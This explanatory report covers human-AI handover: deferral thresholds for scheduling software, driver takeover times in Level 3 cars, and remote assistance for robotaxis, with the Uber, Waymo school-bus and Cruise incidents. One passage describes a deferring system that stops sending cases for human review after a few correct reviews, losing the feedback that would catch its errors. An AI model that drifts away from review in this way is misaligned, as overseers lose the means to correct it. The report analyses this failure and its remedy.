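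A model trained jointly with its deferral rule may perform poorly on the cases it learned to hand to humans, which is a serious drawback if the planner is off sick or a car loses its phone connection. It may also need retraining when the staff change. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) analyse both this joint training and a two-stage alternative, which learns only the deferral rule for a finished model. The two-stage version sacrifices some specialization, but the company keeps a model that it has tested on every kind of case.

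### Several experts and limited budgets

With several experts, counting the model as one of them, the two-stage loss is the chosen expert's fee plus a penalty for any mistakes. Training becomes harder, however. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the natural extension of the 2020 method adds a reward for every expert who is right. If six of eight experts get a case right, that case counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Easy cases then dominate training, although the system most needs to learn from the hard ones.

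The proposed remedy estimates the model's answer separately from each expert's chance of being right. On a benchmark of small photographs with 32 simulated experts, this gave 91.9% accuracy, against 90.8% for a classifier working alone. An older method's accuracy fell from 86.0% with eight experts to 78.3% with 32. On a dataset of forest types, however, the new method's classifier scored 94.1% and the whole system 93.4%, which suggests that deferring slightly reduced accuracy.

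An expert's error rate can also depend on what information they receive. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to choose both the expert and any extra information to buy for them. If each mistake costs $40 and a 50-cent traffic report cuts a planner's error rate from 6% to 3% on some group of slots, the report saves $1.20 per case on average and is worth buying. The researchers tested their method on two datasets, including a fact-checking benchmark.

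Learning which experts are good at which cases can take many queries, because standard training asks every expert about every case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that asks at most one expert per case and chooses the cases where the remaining candidate rules disagree most. On ten public datasets, it reached similar accuracy with about 35% to 40% of the usual queries when there were two possible answers, and under 30% when there were more. Each simulated expert was always right about one class and guessed on the others. Real planners' strengths are unlikely to divide so neatly, so the reduction in queries could be smaller in a depot.

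After training, the limit is usually the experts' time. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that the best rule subtracts a "shadow price" from each expert's expected performance, set just high enough that no expert gets more than their share of cases. In the parcel example, suppose the planner has time for only 500 of the 10,000 decisions. The next 500 have a 10% error rate, so deferring one of them would save $4.00 and cost $2.80. The shadow price of the planner's time is therefore about $1.20 per case. Adding it to the $2 review cost raises the threshold from 7% to 10%.

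Wu and colleagues also found that assigning tasks in batches of 100 gave slightly fewer errors than assigning them one at a time. A scheduler can do this by ranking a morning's slots together, but a car at a junction can't wait to collect other cases for comparison.

All these results on several experts and limited budgets come from benchmark data. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues, each included one test with real human labels, but both sets were labels of photographs. None of the studies measured what happened when a working depot or vehicle fleet adopted the method.

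### Rare errors and missing outcomes

Perhaps only three of the parcel company's 300 errors involved medicine. Catching all three would be weak evidence that the company's threshold catches most such errors, because a threshold that catches only 37% of them would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. The company can learn more from near misses, such as medicine that arrived with five minutes to spare, if near misses and real failures have the same causes.

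The parcel company can see whether the software's own plans worked, but not whether the plans that planners changed would have worked. Records from before the software arrived have the same problem because people made all the decisions. If planners had always handled the medicine runs, the company would not know the software's error rate on those runs, however many years of records it had.

A company can fill this gap by letting the software decide a few randomly chosen cases that it would normally defer. The riskiest 1,000 decisions have an 18% error rate, so letting the software keep ten of them would cost about $44 more than deferring them. This experiment is cheap for ordinary parcels, but it would be unacceptable for insulin deliveries or when a vehicle meets a cyclist at a junction. In those cases, the company has to use simulation or a test driver instead.

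For a system that answers questions, the missing feedback is instead on the answers it gives alone, because nobody checks them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies this case. If the system is right 70% of the time at some level of confidence, there is a 17% chance that the first five answers sent for review are all correct. A system that relies on this record will then stop sending answers at that level for review, so it will never get the feedback on its mistakes that would correct it.

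The paper's remedy is for the system to act on the low end of the range of accuracies consistent with the evidence. With few reviews the range is wide, so the system keeps asking experts, and it asks less as evidence builds up. In the tests, a language model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. On medical exam questions, even when all 20 agreed, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Treating the share that agreed as the model's actual accuracy led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the cautious method. These tests used benchmark questions and assumed that the experts were always right.

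### After a software update

An update can change what a score means. Suppose a new version of the scheduler defers 4% of decisions instead of 10%. It may be more accurate, or only more confident. Before releasing it, the company should run it on old cases and draw a new curve. This test works if the new version only predicts arrival times, because the company knows when each van arrived. If the new version plans different routes, the old records can't show how those routes would have turned out, so the company needs another silent run or a trial on a few vans.

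Scores from the two versions should not go into the same curve. The Pap smear study found a similar problem when it pooled predictions from five models. Each model had its own calibration, so the same score meant different things in different models, and the pooled curve could differ appreciably from the average of the five separate curves.

The company has to keep checking the threshold after release. With the original threshold, it expects about 1.33% of the software's own decisions to fail, or 27 in a week with 2,000 of them. Chance alone would rarely push the count above 42, so a higher count is a reason to investigate. If the true rate had doubled, the count would pass 42 in about nine weeks out of ten. The error rate among cases just below the threshold is a more direct check. If it is 12% where the formula gives 7%, the threshold is too high and the company should lower it.

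Serious errors at junctions are too rare for weekly counts to be informative. A robotaxi company can instead count more frequent events, such as hard braking or remote assistants rejecting the car's proposed action. These give a faster warning, but the company has to estimate how closely they track crash risk. A change in costs is also a reason to reset the threshold, for example when a company signs a contract with larger refunds or brings in a new team of planners.

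### Thresholds and staffing cuts

A company can reduce the staff it needs by raising the threshold. If the parcel company deferred 500 cases instead of 1,000, it would save $1,000 of the planner's time but lose another $1,600 to mistakes. The saving would appear immediately in the staffing budget, while the losses would be spread across refunds and second trips, possibly in another department's accounts.

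The threshold formula can reveal such a change. If a manager raises the threshold from 7% to 15% while the planner's cost and error rate stay the same, the company is acting as though a missed slot costs about $15 instead of $40. Anyone who proposes the new threshold should have to justify the $15 estimate.

A higher threshold is sometimes the right response to having fewer staff. Under the best policy in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the AI asks for help less readily when the backlog grows or the experts work more slowly. But this policy is calculated for a fixed number of staff. If a company cuts staff and recalculates the threshold, the new threshold may be the best one available and the whole arrangement may still be worse than before. The shadow price measures this loss per case. If it is $1.20, a planner with time for 500 more reviews would save the company about $600 after paying for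 that time.

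## Can a driver in the seat take over in time?

A takeover request from a Level 3 car helps only if the car predicts the hazard early enough for the driver to look up, understand the traffic and act. At motorway speed, a request that comes five seconds later can raise h, the driver's chance of error, from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

### Distance covered during a takeover

| Time | Distance at 30 mph | Distance at 70 mph |
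|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 27 m | 63 m |
| 5 seconds | 67 m | 156 m |
| 10 seconds | 134 m | 313 m |

Suppose a car travelling at 70 mph issues a takeover request 5 seconds before it would hit a stationary truck, but neither brakes nor steers away. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. A driver who starts braking hard after that time stops about a metre short of the truck. A driver who brakes equally hard but starts one second later hits it at about 46 mph.

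A 10-second warning would give both drivers plenty of time, but the car would have to recognise the truck from 313 m away. It can't identify objects as reliably at that distance, so it would also issue takeover requests for shadows and for trucks that turn out to be on the hard shoulder. A designer who wants longer warnings has to accept more false alarms or pay for better sensors.

### Takeover times in experiments

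Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, and five used a real car. Across 520 experimental conditions, the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. These are group averages, so individual drivers varied more. The table shows what changed the average when researchers compared two conditions within a study.

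| Condition | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

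The first row is less worrying than it looks. A slower takeover can be better, because drivers with more time use some of it to check their mirrors and adjust their position.

The evidence on drowsiness is limited. Participants who close their eyes because an experimenter asked them to are not in the same state as drivers who fall asleep after two hours on a motorway, and most studies did not record how drowsy their participants were. Studies also tend to leave drivers who never respond out of the average takeover time, although these drivers are the most likely to crash.

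Takeover times vary much more when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to read a newspaper or monitor the system until it prompted them to take control. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, so the slowest driver would have travelled half a mile before taking control.

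Times from real cars can be much shorter. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, includes 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. The people in those cars were probably test drivers paid to watch the road, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly an owner watching a film would take over.

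Simulator studies may also overestimate how well drivers take over. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant went through nine takeovers, and each request came after only 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving. The participants were doing a memory task, but they knew that a request was coming. A car owner might get the first request after months of uneventful commuting.

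### Designing for slow drivers

Takeover times are skewed because most drivers are fairly quick and a few are much slower. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, which is common for skewed data, the following shares of drivers would not yet have acted when the warning ran out.

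| Length of warning | Drivers who have not acted |
|---|---|
| 4.33 seconds (the average) | 42% |
| 5 seconds | 29% |
| 7 seconds | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 1.2% |
| 15 seconds | 0.06% |

A warning designed for the average driver would therefore come too late for four in ten of these drivers. In the threshold formula, a driver who acts too late counts as a wrong decision, which raises h. If the car takes no action in the meantime, h is at least 29% with a 5-second warning, so the car should hand over only when its own chance of failure is higher than that. With a 10-second warning, h could be as low as 1.2%. For these drivers to be wrong as rarely as the remote assistant in the earlier junction example, once in 10,000 times, the car would have to warn them about 18 seconds ahead, or more than 500 m at 70 mph. Even that assumes that everyone who acts in time does the right thing and that nobody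 is asleep.

Recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds in the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed. Experiments often use seven seconds, but some researchers found that this left drivers with a poor grasp of the situation. With a very long warning, a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss the request to take over as a false alarm.

Liang and colleagues propose varying how early the warning comes instead. The car would use sensors in the cabin and on the road to predict how long this driver needs in this traffic, then add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warnings left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A driver with a phone in hand would get more notice of a motorway exit. But if the car can detect a hazard only 156 m ahead, it can't issue the request any earlier. It can only give the driver more time by slowing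 down beforehand when the driver seems distracted. The car takes 10 seconds to cover 156 m at 35 mph, compared with 5 seconds at 70 mph.

### From touching the wheel to driving well

Some experiments measure takeover time up to the moment the driver's hands reach the wheel. Others measure it up to a deliberate action, typically a 2-degree turn of the wheel or 10% pressure on the brake pedal. The time to get hands and feet into position varies little between situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. The time to a deliberate action varies much more because the driver first has to work out what is happening.

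Recordings from real roads show that the danger can increase after a driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

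Some of this narrowing is unavoidable, since braking takes time to build up and the gap was already closing. In most of these cases the drivers also decided for themselves when to take over, often without any request, and nearly two-thirds of those who braked or steered began before the system switched off. They were awake and had noticed the problem. A Level 3 driver who looks up from a film is less prepared, so a car that stops braking as soon as the driver touches the wheel could make matters worse.

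Drivers also decide differently under time pressure. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran two simulator experiments with 54 participants each, in which the car suggested an action and the driver chose whether to follow it. With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, drivers made close to the best choice, given how they valued safety and time. With less time, they made simple, cautious choices, such as always swerving to avoid a collision, whatever the car advised. Caution is often right, but an unnecessary swerve on a busy motorway can cause a crash.

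### UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between opposing traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h (81 mph). The regulation uses the term "transition demand" for a takeover request.

1. The car shows a visual signal along with a sound or vibration, and switches off any film or game on its built-in screens. It keeps driving and may slow down, but normally must not stop.
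2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the warning stronger and adds a vibration or similar physical signal if it hasn't already.
3. If the driver still has not responded, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no sooner than 10 seconds after the first signal unless something has failed badly. It turns on its hazard lights, brakes fairly gently and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.
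4. After stopping, it stays put until someone drives it away, and the driver can't use the system again before restarting the engine.

At 130 km/h, a car that waits 10 seconds for the driver to respond and then brakes at the regulation's usual limit of 4 m/s² needs 524 m to stop. If the car knows about an event in advance, such as its exit from the motorway, it must demand that the driver take over early enough that it can still stop before the exit if nobody responds. It must issue the demand for an unexpected event, such as roadworks, as soon as it detects the problem.

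While it waits for the driver to take over, the car must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or at a blocked lane, and brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. A driver who sleeps through the demand should therefore end up in a stationary car, which is still dangerous on a motorway. The regulation offers much less protection when the car fails to detect a hazard, as Waymo's cars did with some closed freeway lanes.

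The regulation also requires driver monitoring. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. It then warns the driver, and issues a transition demand if the warning goes unanswered for 15 seconds. In the worst case, the car might drive for nearly a minute after the driver's last sign of availability before it begins to stop. If the driver grips the wheel in response to the demand, the car must also confirm that they are attentive before it ends automated driving, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

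### Level 3 cars on sale

Few people can buy a car that works this way. As of April 2026, Mercedes-Benz and BMW still offered Level 3 systems, but availability was very limited, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). By November, both companies had abandoned Level 3 for the time being, according to *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* in the trade magazine Autohaus.

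Mercedes left its system, Drive Pilot, off the refreshed S-Class. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that in the US, Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, and that drivers paid $2,500 a year in addition to the price of the hardware. The German version worked at up to 95 km/h. BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 in 2024 and decided to drop it from the 7 Series two years later. Stellantis shelved its system in 2025, before selling any.

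By contrast, China issued its first Level 3 permits in December 2025, for trials of one model from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand on designated roads. It is now preparing mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4, with more user training to prevent misuse, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

The European and American withdrawals are weak evidence that drivers can't take over safely. S&P Global attributes them to high costs, low demand, slow regulation and the manufacturer's liability while a Level 3 system is driving. Mercedes and BMW are now promoting advanced Level 2 systems, which work on more roads and leave responsibility with the driver. These systems avoid the formal handover, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time, which people do badly when the car rarely makes a mistake.

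### Why it is hard to watch a reliable system

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Bainbridge cited wartime research on vigilance, which found that after about half an hour even motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens. Operators also lose skill when they rarely do the task by hand, yet the situations the machine cannot handle tend to need more skill than usual.

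Drivers can therefore become worse at supervising a system as it improves. A driver who has to take over every ten minutes stays alert and in practice, but one who has to take over once a year comes to see watching as pointless. The designer can't take h from tests with alert drivers and assume that it will stay the same as p falls.

Air France Flight 447 shows that more time does not always make a takeover safe. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The crew had more than four minutes before it hit the sea, far longer than any driver gets, but French investigators concluded that they never recognised the stall. All 228 people on board died. The crew had to take over at cruising altitude, where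 they had little practice flying by hand, while their instruments contradicted each other.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the one operator in the seat was responsible for watching the road and intervening. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

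| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software determines that she is in the car's path and that it can't steer around her, and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car begins to slow gently and an alarm sounds |
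| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg and 39 mph when it hit her. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. An attentive driver could probably have stopped or steered around her in the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact.

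Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the software did not warn the operator. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the system was designed only to slow the car gently and sound an alarm. The alarm therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 m from Herzberg and it was too late for anyone to help.

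The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. They looked up roughly a second before the impact. The Safety Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators had contributed. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. It had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

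In terms of the threshold formula, Uber gave heavy weight to avoiding needless braking and assumed that the operator's h was low. A one-second delay could seem safe only under that assumption, and a camera pointed at the operator was already recording evidence against it.

### Removing the driver from the fallback role

One response is to stop relying on the driver. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, let employees try a motorway system in 2013 and filmed some of them using their phones, putting on make-up or napping at speed. It then dropped the system and concentrated on cars that need no driver. The UN adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 and expects them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

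Others want to keep the driver and improve the handover, with better monitoring, longer warnings and more training. *A Markov Decision Process approach to human-autonomous driving control logic* (Vermunt, 2020) describes MEDIATOR, a European project for a system that would continually compare the fitness of the driver and the software and give control to whichever is fitter. If mist ahead is about to hide the lane markings, the car would hand over before reaching it. It could also try to wake a drowsy driver first. Vermunt tested the decision logic only in simulation, with simple stand-ins for the driver and the car.

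The case for removing the driver is stronger for sudden hazards than for planned handovers. No monitoring system can lengthen a 2-second warning to 10 seconds, and a car that can keep itself safe for 10 seconds while an inattentive person starts paying attention already has most of what it needs to stop by itself. For planned handovers, such as a motorway exit several minutes away, the driver can be useful because a slow response leads only to a missed exit or a stop in a lay-by.

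Better monitoring is still worthwhile in the many Level 2 cars already on the road, whose drivers have to catch the software's mistakes without being asked to take over. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA warns against underestimating the demands on people who supervise these systems, and argues that users should not be responsible while an automated system is driving. A car without a driver in reserve can still get stuck, and someone outside it then has to help.

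## How do driverless vehicles get help from remote staff?

Most of the people who help driverless vehicles work at desks in other cities, and at most companies they can only answer questions or suggest a path. The fullest public account of their work is a set of letters that seven American companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, after he asked how they use remote staff. The companies were Aurora, which runs driverless trucks (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*), Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro. They were defending themselves to a critic, so the letters are better evidence of how each system is meant to work than of how well it works.

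### One request from start to finish

Waymo (2024) explains its remote assistance with the example of a car that reaches a construction site where an unusual pattern of cones could mean either a lane shift or a closure. The car sends a question, such as which lanes are open, and software matches it with an agent who has passed the training for that kind of request. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, a car may send a question even when it could confidently proceed, because the extra context adds a safeguard.

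The car stays in control while it waits for an answer and keeps working on the problem. For example, it might see another vehicle drive through the gap in the cones and no longer need help. Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

If the doubt remains, the agent views the car's exterior camera feeds and a 3D view of what its software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The questions may be multiple-choice, and an agent can give the car a path to follow, according to the Arizona broadcaster ABC15. Agents answer in seconds, on average. The agent then takes the next request from any car in the fleet, so nobody watches a particular car throughout its trip.

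The car checks a path suggested by a remote agent before following it. In one case Waymo filmed, a car held back because a cyclist was about to enter the path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed that it merge again, and the car merged.

Asking early lowers the average cost of a request. If an answered question costs $1 in staff time and nine in ten questions resolve themselves before anyone answers, asking costs about 10 cents on average. The lower cost does not make the remote agent more accurate. An agent may still be wrong more often than a confident car, so asking makes such a car safer only if the car weighs the answer against its own evidence.

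### What remote staff may do

| Company | What remote staff may do | Remote driving | Where staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | No, apart from a 2 mph recovery tool that staff have used only in training | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | No, the truck's design rules it out | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Texas, California |

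An Aurora truck might request help from remote specialists at an unusual road closure. The company compares these specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The truck follows their advice only when it can find a safe way to do so.

Waymo has a recovery tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. With it, a specially trained agent could prompt the car to creep out of the traffic lane at fixed steering angles.

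Tesla's remote operators may take the controls only after every other option has failed, and only if the car is stationary or barely moving. Tesla argues that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or a first responder. That wait can matter in an emergency. Axios reports in *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to get in and move it.

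A remote driver might clear a blocked road sooner, but might also hit something. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes while Tesla's remote staff were driving. In July 2025, an operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May, an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston was driving at 2 mph when it hit a tree stump hidden in the grass.

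Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but successful interventions would not appear in crash reports. Tesla does not publish how often its operators drive, so it is unclear whether three crashes is a bad record. The speed limit kept the impacts small, since a car at 9 mph has less than a tenth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph.

### Why advice tolerates more delay than driving

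Senator Markey also asked about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between a vehicle and its remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the companies' answers, gives these one-way figures.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 milliseconds | Not published |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 milliseconds | Not published |
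| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not published |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to staff, 80 back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

The senator's office cites research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues which suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels 4 m in that time. A remote driver has to wait for the picture to arrive, and the command then takes time to get back to the car. If someone in the Philippines drove a Waymo car at 30 mph, it would travel nearly 7 m during those two delays, and further while the driver reacted. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the car would travel about 2 m during the same delays, so it could still hit a nearby obstacle.

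Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares the company's communication delays to the blink of an eye. Delays matter much less for advice than for remote driving because the car brakes and steers itself while it waits. It can stop for a cyclist, for example, without waiting for a reply. Vehicles that request help are also often stationary or moving slowly, and half a second makes no difference when the problem is a closed road.

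Markey's office objects that danger can arise within tenths of a second, so staff need up-to-date information. That objection would be decisive if cars asked people how to avoid collisions, but Waymo says its requests are not meant for that. The total delay matters more than the network delay, because it also includes the seconds an agent spends looking and typing. If an agent sees an empty crossing and approves a path just before a child steps out, the car has to detect the child itself, and cutting the network delay by 100 milliseconds would hardly help.

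The senator also complained that Waymo's staff in the Philippines, about half of its agents, need a local driving licence but not an American one. This may matter more than the other complaint, because someone who has never driven under American rules could plausibly misjudge American road signs more often, which would raise h. Waymo says it trains these staff on local road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to staff in the US. Neither Waymo nor the senator has published error rates for the two groups.

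### How often staff intervene

All seven companies declined to say how often remote staff help their vehicles. Senator Markey's office argues that frequent help would mean the vehicles still depend heavily on people, which would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. It also sees the refusals as a reason to doubt the companies' openness. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

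Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its system performs. Most requests resolve before anyone answers, and software improvements have reduced requests per mile. The company also considers the figures a trade secret.

Waymo's objection to the raw count is sound, because a car that asks for help whenever a second opinion might be useful will make more requests than one that asks only when stuck, and may be safer. But the senator also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. The objection does not apply to that figure, which would leave out requests that resolved themselves.

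Motional said that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but it does not show that they need less help overall. The percentages would be the same if sessions about obstacles had fallen from 90 to 6 while all other sessions rose from 10 to 94, leaving the total at 100.

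Even the rate of answered requests would be hard to interpret alone. A company can halve it by improving the software or by raising the threshold for requesting help, but only better software makes the cars safer. Readers would also need to know h, the share of answers that were wrong. Waymo measures its agents' correctness and handling time, so it presumably has an estimate of h. To show with 95% confidence that h is no higher than 1 in 10,000, it would need to check about 30,000 answers and find no mistakes.

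### The Austin school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so the law required other drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

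A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, one of them behind the Waymo, but there was no crash.

The car would have obeyed the law by staying where it was, but it asked a remote agent and followed the agent's wrong answer. The agents' error rate, h, cannot be estimated from a single error, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many similar questions its agents have answered correctly. But the error does show that h is above zero, even for a question that most drivers could answer at a glance.

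The agent's mistake is unlikely to be due to the lack of a US driving licence or to out-of-date pictures, the two possibilities Markey's office asked about. The agent worked in Michigan, and the staff Waymo described as having foreign licences are in the Philippines. The stop arms were out before the question and after the answer, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown them. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the scene or pressed the wrong button. The Safety Board has not yet given a cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

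All the companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. A vehicle can more easily reject a dangerous path than a false statement about its surroundings. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car's sensors can detect the conflict. In Austin, the agent told the car that the signals were off, which it had been unable to determine for itself. Once the software accepted this, it had no legal reason to wait, and the lane ahead may well have been clear.

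In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman raises a related objection to Waymo's claim that its staff only give guidance. He suggests that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light may be performing part of the driving task, even if the car remains "in charge". The Austin case supports him, because the agent in effect decided which traffic rule applied without ever touching the controls.

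A car can guard against such mistakes by combining the agent's answer with its own estimate. Suppose it stops for 1,000 buses that each have a 90% chance of showing active signals, and that agents misread 1 bus in 100. Agents would wrongly answer "No" for 9 of the 900 buses with active signals, and rightly answer "No" for 99 of the other 100. So after a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still 9 in 108, or about 8%. The car should stay put, because waiting does little harm and is only necessary until the bus drives off. If a second agent independently answered "No" as well, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

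Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an update released in August 2025 caused some cars that had stopped for a bus to move off too early, because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, two months before the agent's mistake, but the new software could not protect a car from a wrong answer by remote staff.

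In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had worked, because most of the known violations happened after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Koopman notes that Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours and that the company refused. Waymo would have lost some rides by stopping at those times, but children's safety would not have depended on the software or the agents recognising a bus.

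### When nobody answers

A Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without help. Aurora says its trucks will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers them. A Waymo car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars stay stopped if remote staff cannot resolve the problem, and the company may send an employee.

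Markey's office sees these arrangements as evidence that the vehicles rely on timely information from people. They do need people to get moving again, but that is different from needing them to avoid a crash. This difference is less reassuring when a car stops somewhere dangerous or blocks other traffic, as in the San Francisco power cut. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers that it had found a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

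Pulling over can also injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over. The car dragged her about 6 m, at up to 7.7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

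Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash. Cruise then recalled 950 cars and changed their software so they would stay still after a similar collision.

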